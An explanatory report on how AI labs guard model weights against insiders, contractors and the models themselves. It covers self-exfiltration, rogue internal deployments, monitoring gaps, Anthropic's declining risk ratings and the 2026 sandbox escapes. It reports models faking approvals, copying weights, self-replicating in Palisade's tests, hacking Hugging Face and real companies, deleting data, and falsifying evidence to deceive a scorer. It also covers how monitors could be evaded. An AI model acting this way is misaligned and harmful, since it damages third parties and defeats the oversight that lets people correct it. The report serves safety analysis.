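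In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to how Anthropic relies on such a list. He argues that showing eight chosen scenarios to be unlikely is little evidence about the ones nobody chose. The outside review by the evaluation group METR could do little to cover those other scenarios. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report.

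For now, the best reason to prepare for employees who act on a model's behalf is that it need not take much extra work. Such an employee would still need permission to reach the weights, just like one acting for a state or for money.

### Fewer people, and never one alone

The simplest way to reduce the danger is to give fewer people access to the weights. Anthropic set out plans for this in October 2024. Each role would get only the permissions it needed, and the company would divide sensitive assets into compartments, so that one disloyal or careless employee could expose only part of them. Researchers would get tools that let them work with models without direct access to the weights.

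The next step is multi-party approval, a rule that no one person can grant or use sensitive access alone. Anthropic's version, which it calls two-party control, applies to any employee who needs access to model weights. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key and gives a reason for the request. A second person must then authorise it in real time. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

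Requiring a second employee to approve each request makes one employee's stolen password much less useful to an outsider. It also makes defection harder, because an insider must deceive or recruit a colleague. Suppose one in 1,000 employees with access would help a thief. If the requester and approver were chosen at random and their loyalties were independent, both would be willing to help in only one case in a million.

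Real pairs offer less protection than that. A thief can choose whom to ask, and people who work together may share a grievance. Approvers can also become careless, especially if they see many legitimate requests from colleagues they trust. If a model that both people use every day tried to win them over, their decisions might not be independent.

Multi-party approval also has to cover the software that handles the weights, because an employee who can't open the weights file might change a program that can. Anthropic therefore requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, along with digital signatures that show who made each change. It saves time by using Claude to help review routine changes, particularly to less sensitive files. But Claude's review is not an independent check if the employee who made the change is working for Claude.

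The second approval must also come from a real person. According to rud.is, an AI agent faked approval for its own change to an outside software project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. Physical keys help because an agent that controls a second person's account does not automatically have that person's key.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly Anthropic applies these rules. In May 2025 it said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. The August 2026 report lists ten controls, including two-party approval, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which.

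### Watching the staff

An insider-threat programme is meant to detect warning signs before or during a theft. Anthropic's 2024 plans included teaching employees about the risk, encouraging them to report concerns, and staging simulated insider attacks. The company also planned to plant fake model weights, with an alarm to detect anyone opening them. Employees have no normal reason to open these files, so the alarm should lead to few false accusations. In 2026 Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets personnel strictly and monitors insider risk.

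Labs are recruiting intelligence veterans for internal security. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. In August 2025, OpenAI put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

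People with this background know how states approach employees, which few software engineers have had reason to learn. But vetting and monitoring have sometimes failed even at their former agencies. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. According to Lawfare, the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while living far beyond his visible means.

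Labs have fewer investigative powers than the FBI and the CIA, and their staff have not accepted the restrictions of government secrecy, so labs would probably not do much better at finding a patient spy. Their programmes seem more likely to catch someone like Ding, who left a trail on his employer's network.

### Contractors and outside testers

Labs could respond to the Mythos Preview incident by giving contractors less access and vetting them better, but limiting what each account can do is probably the better investment. Most data labellers need access to only a narrow set of tasks, through an account that stops working when the job ends. Background checks on 50,000 people would be slow and expensive, and would still miss some people who pose a risk.

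Outside testers are a harder case, because a useful test may require deep access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts about this for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper supported by Google. The paper distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send questions and read answers. Grey-box access gives them a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data.

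The paper proposes that labs match their controls to the depth of a tester's access. A tester should see only what the test requires, for only as long as it takes, and the lab and the tester should agree on who is responsible for each safeguard. The proposal is sensible, although the paper's risk severity ratings come from workshops and expert consultation, as RAND's feasibility scores did.

Labs can also give outsiders too little access. Hurel and colleagues describe labs that restrict access for security reasons, leaving testers without the information they need to do their work. The METR review is a mild example. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. By contrast, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring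 early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A lab that kept all outsiders away would have fewer people in a position to steal from it, but it might also leave such weaknesses unfixed.

### What the measures cost

Monitoring reduces the staff's privacy, and most of the people it affects will be innocent. In a lab with 5,000 employees, two of them thieves, a system that caught both but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would put about 50 honest people under suspicion. More intrusive monitoring might reduce the errors, but few employees would want their company to look through their bank accounts, as investigators eventually did to catch Ames.

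Foreign staff are likely to face more than their share of suspicion. Much of Silicon Valley's technical talent is of Asian descent, and City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes rising concern about xenophobia, particularly in high-trust jobs. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria indicated he would probably not dismiss the espionage charges against Ding, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

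Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal model weights. Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow, were both Americans in trusted positions. A lab still has some reason to consider nationality, because a state can more easily threaten people whose families live under its control. Requiring more than one person to approve each request for the weights avoids much of the unfairness of judging staff by nationality, because the rule applies to everyone.

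Whistleblowers may copy confidential documents as evidence that a lab has broken its safety promises, and monitoring might not distinguish this from what Ding did. Closer monitoring also makes it easier for a lab to find out who spoke to a regulator or a journalist. In early 2026, Anthropic updated its policy against retaliation, adding channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Such a policy will reassure staff only if they believe that the people who monitor them won't use what they find to punish someone for reporting.

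Rules protecting the weights should hardly affect whistleblowers, who need documents and messages rather than the model files. Limiting what employees may know is a greater threat to whistleblowing, because employees can't report problems they never hear about.

Those broader rules also slow research. OpenAI's "information tenting" limits which employees can see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects in shared spaces, as McKay explains in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building of its Superintelligence Lab, according to Constantin. City AM points out that such separation leaves fewer people to improve a model. It also leaves fewer to find the model's faults. A researcher who never learns that another team has seen the same strange behaviour in its model could lose months, whereas asking a colleague to approve access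 to the weights may take a few minutes.

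## When the model itself is the thief

Labs now let AI models work as agents on internal systems, with permissions much like an employee's. A model in that position could attempt self-exfiltration, the theft of its own weights. In the scenario Anthropic assesses, the model copies its weights (or another model's) to an outside server and sets up the software it needs to run there. It then pays for or steals more computing power to keep running, and operates without monitoring or other safeguards.

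In a rogue internal deployment, by contrast, the model runs inside its developer's own systems without permission or oversight, either as a complete copy on its own AI chips or as a program with special privileges that sends requests to the lab's existing service. The lab can still find and shut down such a deployment, which it can't do with a copy on someone else's server. But a cap on how much data may leave the network won't prevent a rogue deployment, because the weights don't have to leave.

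According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, a rogue internal deployment poses a significant risk only if the model can keep operating effectively. But weights that have left the lab are dangerous even if the model can do nothing after it escapes, because criminals or a foreign state might steal them from a less secure server.

Copying an open-weight model from one computer to another is not self-exfiltration in this sense, even if the model does the copying. Anyone can download those weights, so no secret leaks and the developer loses no control it still had. But a model that copies itself this way does show some of the skills it would need to escape.

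### Leike's essay and the argument in six steps

Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, drew attention to the idea in a 2023 essay, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. Researchers had begun to measure whether models could replicate themselves, help develop weapons, persuade people, find security flaws and make long-term plans. Leike welcomed this work and argued that self-exfiltration belonged among the key capabilities to watch.

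Theft by the model itself is worth treating separately because almost everything a lab can do about a misaligned model, such as retraining it or switching it off, depends on controlling the machines it runs on. The lab may get several chances to correct a model that can't escape, but otherwise it has to rely on the model not trying to.

The full argument for expecting a disaster has six steps:

1. The model wants to leave, or at least acts as if it does.
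2. It has an opening.
3. It is able to use the opening.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. It finds computers to run on.
6. It then does serious harm.

Several of these six steps depend on the same general abilities, so one advance could make them more likely together. A model that gets better at hacking, for example, may also get better at hiding and at making money. If each step had a 50% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be one in 64. At 80% per step, it would be about one in four. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

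### Whether a model would try

The best evidence against the argument is that researchers have not seen models try to escape on their own initiative in realistic conditions. Anthropic (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 in many staged situations that made escape look easy, and the model never tried to escape unprompted. It attempted self-exfiltration only in unusual conversations that led it, over many turns, to believe that escaping was the ethical choice. Anthropic still couldn't rule out rare attempts if the model clearly understood that the company was about to retire it.

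In 2024, models in invented settings occasionally tried to copy files that they took to be their weights. Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* quotes one test in which o1 did this in 2% of cases.

A more recent study, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), summarises what the evaluation group learned from access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. However, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

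A model might steal its own weights without having a lasting desire for freedom. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignores instructions and common sense to get around a technical obstacle. The company thinks the most likely cause of a self-exfiltration attempt would be an especially bad case of this, perhaps during a long and difficult task for which a copy on an outside server would be useful. It considers such an extreme violation unlikely and expects that the model would not try to hide it. A model might also steal its weights while acting out a story about an AI that escapes.

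The lack of observed attempts is also weaker evidence if a model can hide its intentions. A misaligned model might decide that getting caught is too risky and behave well for months. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 would have done this without giving some sign, because they are poor at keeping secrets. That inference is reasonable for those models, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a smarter model might understand the risks of failure better and hold back until long after it had gained the ability to succeed. If so, a good record would be weaker evidence about each new generation.

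### Openings, and the skill to use them

Mythos Preview has plenty of opportunities for theft, because Anthropic's staff use it widely for research, model training and security, and occasionally give it relatively sensitive access. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that limits on the model's access weren't enough on their own to rule out any of its six risk scenarios. It also acknowledged that its sandboxes may sometimes contain mistakes that would let such a capable model escape, and the containment failures later that year made this concern more credible.

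But a model that escapes its sandbox is far from obtaining the weights. The network it reaches may not contain them, and the model would still have to get past two-party approval and move a very large file unnoticed.

A lab may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and only one of them has to find a gap in the lab's security. An earlier model might even have left a flaw in the lab's code for a later one to find. But running many copies also helps the lab, because it has more behaviour to observe.

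Anthropic's view of whether its models have the necessary skill has changed as the models have changed. In 2025 the company thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that an agent based on Opus 4, with a typical technical employee's permissions, could take its own weights without someone stopping it. Anthropic had not tested this directly. It thought its security protected it fairly well against agents that were less capable than human experts or knew little about its systems.

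That protection is less reassuring against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity. METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. A thief needs all three, so a model would probably be worse at stealing its weights than its programming skill suggests.

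A direct test would be more informative. Anthropic said in its February 2026 report that its conclusions would be undermined if a model not substantially more capable than Opus 4.6 were found to be able to exfiltrate weights, or a similar amount of similarly protected data. A lab could test for this with dummy files about the size of the weights, without risking a real model.

### Whether anyone would stop it in time

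Stealing the weights would take considerable planning. Anthropic expects a model would have to do much of this planning in its written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. Monitoring software could detect the planning there. The model's first attempt might also fail, which would give the lab time to strengthen its defences.

METR's findings support part of this. The most advanced models it studied relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The METR researcher who found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring needed only modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they cover a model's reasoning. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

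This assurance depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. Anthropic noted in April that Mythos Preview appeared better than earlier models at keeping signs of a hidden task out of its written reasoning. Anthropic also knew of gaps in its monitoring, but doubted that the model had enough information about them to exploit them.

A calculation in Anthropic's April update shows why a model whose copies can't coordinate would find it hard to attack exactly once. Suppose there are *n* good opportunities, and the model takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. Even then, the chance is only 44% with three opportunities, and it falls towards 37% as the number grows. With many opportunities, the model would not attack at all about 37% of the time, and about 26% of the time it would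 attack more than once, giving monitors more than one chance to catch it.

Catching a model on a later attempt is more useful against slow sabotage than against theft. A lab that catches a model's third attempt to plant errors in safety research can go back and look for the other two. Catching a second attempt to copy the weights does not undo the theft if the first attempt succeeded. Anthropic argues that a quick response could still reduce the damage considerably, presumably because the escaped copy would need time to establish itself. But most of Anthropic's monitoring reviews what models have already done, so stopping the first attempt depends mainly on the controls that block actions as they happen.

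### Computers to run on, and Palisade's tests

An escaped frontier model would need many AI chips, and someone would have to pay for them. In 2025 Anthropic expected that a model would struggle to deal with a computing provider and sources of money without arousing suspicion. In February 2026 Anthropic saw a substantial chance that an escaped Opus 4.6 would shut down because it ran out of money or hit technical errors, even if nobody was looking for it.

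A model could avoid paying for computers by breaking into other people's. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a test of whether models could do this and install a working copy on the machines they broke into. Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the test was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind.

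Palisade set up an isolated network of computers with deliberate security flaws and told AI agents to break in and replicate. Models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights through the commercial service Palisade used, so they installed Qwen's weights instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. In both cases the new copy could then attack another machine.

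The larger Qwen model, with 122 billion weights, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the type of flaw. A smaller but newer Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, succeeded in 33% and needed only one AI chip. GPT-5.4 also reached 33%. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from about 5% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6 less than a year later.

The main objection is that the network was unusually easy to attack. The researchers had put a flaw in every target, and the network had no system to detect and block intruders. Live in the Future points out that in the real world, an agent would also have to find vulnerable machines by itself and work out which ones had enough computing power. Palisade acknowledges these limits. Its public simulator extrapolates from the test results and gives a figure of 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus 4.6,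 but Palisade presents this as a theoretical maximum, not a forecast.

The tests also leave out the hardest part of self-exfiltration. The two Qwen models take up only about 54 and 244 gigabytes, far less than a frontier model, and no lab was guarding them. Because Palisade told the agents to replicate, the results are evidence about their ability to do it, not about whether a model would choose to. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about an AI getting out of control.

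Palisade's results make it more plausible that an escaped model could find computers to run on after its money ran out. Many real computers are poorly protected. Far fewer of them have enough AI chips for a frontier model, and their owners tend to watch them closely because the chips are expensive, so a small model could hide in many more places than a large one.

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks autonomous replication into component tasks and checks whether models can do them, using simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. A model that can't do every task probably can't replicate by itself. A model that can do them all might still fail, because it would have to combine the skills over a long period without a serious mistake.

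### How much harm an escaped model could do

Anthropic doubts that an escaped model would do as much harm as one that stayed inside the lab. A misaligned model inside a lab could distort safety research or corrupt its successors' training data, while a copy on a rented server would lose that influence and have to spend much of its effort on surviving. Anthropic adds that catching a model trying to escape would arguably do more good than a successful escape would do harm, because a clear attempt would be a valuable warning.

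That comparison depends on how likely the lab is to catch the model. The warning might well be worth more than the risk to a lab that would catch nine attempts in ten, but a lab that would catch only one in ten would mostly get the damage without the warning. Anthropic's argument therefore weakens as models get better at avoiding detection, even if the harm an escaped model can do stays the same.

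If a strange conversation pushes a model into stealing its weights, the escaped copy starts afresh and does not automatically share the original's intentions. Anthropic argued in April that something would then have to induce the newly independent model to cooperate, which makes a subtle escape harder. But its tests of Opus 4 in 2025 suggest that this might not be much of an obstacle. Once Opus 4 was on an outside server with altered instructions, it was very likely to keep pursuing the goals in those instructions. It did not seem to treat running without authorisation as a problem, and it seemed unlikely to report its escape or delete itself. Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that the model would pursue goals leading directly to catastrophe.

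As with any other theft, the harm also depends on which models are already available. According to rud.is, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is right, an escaped Mythos 5 would add less danger than its reputation suggests. A lab's best internal model could add more. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

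### How Anthropic's safeguards have slipped

Anthropic lists reasons to think self-exfiltration is unlikely or would do limited harm, and rates each as a strong, moderate or weak "mitigating factor". For Mythos Preview in April 2026, it rated the model's lack of inclination to escape and the limited stakes of an escape as moderate. It rated monitoring as weak, and weight security as weak even when combined with sandboxes and other blocking measures. Its two earlier assessments covered nearly the same factors, so the assessments can be compared.

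| Mitigating factor | Opus 4 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring would detect an attempt | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Security would protect the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| The model would struggle to sustain itself | Moderate | Weak | Not listed separately |
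| An escape would do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

In about six months, every factor that depends on the model's limited abilities became weaker or dropped off the list, although Anthropic still thought in April that running independently for long would be near or beyond the limits of what Mythos Preview could do. The comparison is not exact, partly because Anthropic's 2025 rating for detection also reflected the chance that a computing provider would become suspicious.

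Anthropic said in April that its monitoring had improved since the release of Opus 4.6, but the wording of its three assessments suggests that the models improved faster. In 2025 and February 2026, it expected a model to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. In April, it wrote only that Mythos Preview "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". It still thought that any given attempt was "somewhat unlikely to succeed", but this offers little reassurance because a lab can't undo a successful theft.

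The case for safety now rests mainly on the two factors that Anthropic still rates as moderate: the model probably won't try to escape, and an escape probably wouldn't be catastrophic. Both are judgements about how a model would behave, which are harder for outsiders to check than a limit on network traffic. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date. It still put the overall risk from the model's misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and attributed the increase to the model's much greater capabilities.

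### Staying inside without permission

By Anthropic's ratings, the company had even less protection against a rogue internal deployment. It rated only one factor as moderate, the likelihood that Mythos Preview would not use such a deployment to cause harm. It rated the likelihood that the model would not set one up as weak, down from moderate for Opus 4.6. A model might start a rogue deployment for an ordinary reason, such as getting around a missing permission or a limit on how many requests it can make.

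The scarcity of AI chips offers some protection. Many people at Anthropic might notice if something were using chips that their own projects needed, and somewhat fewer might notice a large volume of unexplained requests to its models. Anthropic rates this as a weak factor too, because a small deployment would use few chips and could look like another forgotten experiment.

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents at all four companies it studied plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

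A model that stays inside has to avoid every new safeguard the lab introduces, whereas an escaped model has to get past the lab's defences only once. But a rogue deployment could be a first step towards escape. Anthropic thinks its monitoring is somewhat likely to detect a rogue deployment before the model uses it for something worse. It names weight theft as one of the main remaining dangers, because a quick theft might be over before anyone responded.

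### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to rud.is, the main reason was an outside test in which models took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it chose the higher rating as a precaution.

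The rating covers eight scenarios together, including sabotage of research and government decisions, so it does not show how much more likely Anthropic thinks self-exfiltration has become. For self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployments, the August report argued that the company would probably catch the model and limit the damage.

Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop self-exfiltration in future, and he rejects its argument that it could limit the harm afterwards. He writes that he sees no reason to presume the result would not be "quite bad" if Model 2 escaped. He does agree that current models are probably poor at acting covertly and that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

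Part of this disagreement is about timing, since Anthropic's rating applies only to the models it had in July 2026, while Mowshowitz is asking whether the same defences would hold against their successors. Anthropic could be right about its current models and still have no good answer to his question. The decline in Anthropic's own ratings between October 2025 and April 2026 gives his concern considerable support.

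Mowshowitz's objection to the monitoring argument also applies to current models. Anthropic assumes that a model planning something serious would reveal itself at least once. Mowshowitz doubts that the warning would stand out, because labs already detect many smaller kinds of misbehaviour and keep using the models. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task might look much like one that is testing a way to escape, and a busy reviewer could treat both as the same known problem.

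Mowshowitz also found a flaw in the claim that the arguments still supported "very low". Anthropic's total includes the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, for instance by tampering with its training data. The company rated that risk alone as "low", so the total can't be "very low". He leaned towards "medium", but conceded that the choice is partly a matter of feeling, since he knows of no strict definition that separates the three labels.

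## Sandbox failures and what the 2026 incidents showed

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence about whether labs could contain their models came from staged tests. Then, within about two weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that models had acted without permission on the real internet during tests.

### What a sandbox restricts

Labs train agents inside sandboxes because some of the actions an agent tries during training would do harm on a real network. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. They restrict which programs a model can use and can keep its actions from affecting anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI also cuts off internet access for some tasks.

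The model's weights normally stay outside the sandbox, on the lab's AI chips, while software passes the model's commands to the sandbox and returns the results. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox can reach more systems, but the lab still runs the model and can stop the agent by stopping the model's output.

Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because agents need things from outside, and every connection that supplies them is a possible way out. OpenAI, for example, let its agents install software through an internal package service, which could reach the internet to fetch new packages.

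The simplest failure is a wrong setting, such as a connection that someone meant to close but left open. A model needs no hacking skill to use that connection and may not detect that it has left the test environment.

A sandbox can also contain an unfixed flaw, either a zero-day that the lab may have no fix for or a public flaw that it may not have dealt with yet. OpenAI's agents exploited both kinds in July.

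Permissions can also be wider than the task needs. Many jobs in OpenAI's research environment shared one set of credentials for the package service, so agents that should have been isolated could all write to the same place. In a replayed test that OpenAI described in July, a long-running internal model looked through its owner's other machines without good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

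A lab can check its settings before every run and remove unnecessary permissions, but these steps don't fix flaws that nobody has found. It therefore needs further layers of protection that still hold when one fails.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work offline and alone.

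Agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and limited internal data. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

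The agents had reached the internet by 26 May, during training. Around that time, an internal team saw them exchanging messages and using internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

A third chance came on 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents crashed the package service. Responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and testing resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

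Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected them to the break-in. This was twelve days after the latest sandbox breach and almost eight weeks after the first.

Staff had seen parts of the problem at least three times, so more alarms might not have helped much. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the agents had built a message board, or how significant the agents' communication was. This is worrying for weight security because a lab has to understand an early warning before a copy of the weights gets out.

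OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate the software's ability, because OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to get better at spotting this behaviour.

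### METR's investigation

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

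Much of the trouble began with tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating.

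The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's summary places more emphasis on agents looking up solutions online, but it also describes agents continuing the attack for days after they had the right flag. The check they were guarding against did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

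Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. A few refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical", and some others objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that METR could look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the official scope as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. Under either scope, METR could not examine the earlier training incidents or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

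METR also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on *LessWrong*, where commenters objected to its scope and the small size of the team. They also pointed out that the investigators couldn't question the main model and had to rely on AI to read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did most of that reading. METR noticed that an AI analyst had failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

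Another complaint was that OpenAI could redact the report. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also invited the team back twice and gave it more data. But METR acknowledges that it took care not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting choices.

Some of the evidence was also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had made small falsifications to deceive the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see, and that it found little sign of agents trying to deceive human reviewers.

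Even so, METR's finding on motive is fairly well supported for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents discussed the scorer with one another at length, and hundreds of them spent days on projects that made sense only if the goal was to beat it. The finding doesn't cover what they did inside OpenAI after 13 July.

### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

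All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, described the July disclosures as sandbox escapes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the models had not technically escaped, which fits Anthropic's statement that they had nothing to "hack out" of.

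The models still did real damage. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

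Nobody at Anthropic noticed this while it was happening, although individual runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to 北京商报, two of the affected companies also noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic first attributed the July cases mainly to operational failure, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the original transcripts, changed some of the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they acted differently. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

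Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but proceeded as if the test allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic now blames two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

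The experiments are also a reason to be cautious about METR's finding, which relies partly on what agents wrote about their own motives. METR has since agreed to investigate all four Anthropic cases. Under the initial eight-week agreement, it can interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is broader access than it had at OpenAI.

### A test with internet access on purpose

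On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the institute found 19 instances in which Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks.

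The institute had chosen not to block the access the model used in this case, so no barrier failed. A sandbox can't stop a model from misusing access it was legitimately given. Many useful agents need the internet, so in ordinary work a lab often has to rely on monitoring, narrow permissions and the model's own restraint.

### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks from late July and announced tighter sandboxes on 18 August. On 20 September another agent escaped its sandbox. It was working on an information-search task without internet access when it found a gap in the network restrictions that let it send queries to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Fortune).

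The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and notified staff three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI said the incident was less serious than earlier ones. It blocked the route at two layers and decided not to restart the training run. On 25 September it announced that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. Customers could still use ChatGPT.

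Kahn concluded that OpenAI's earlier improvements had been insufficient. That is a fair judgment of the sandbox's containment, but OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice a problem from days to minutes. Its means of stopping a model were less impressive, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed.

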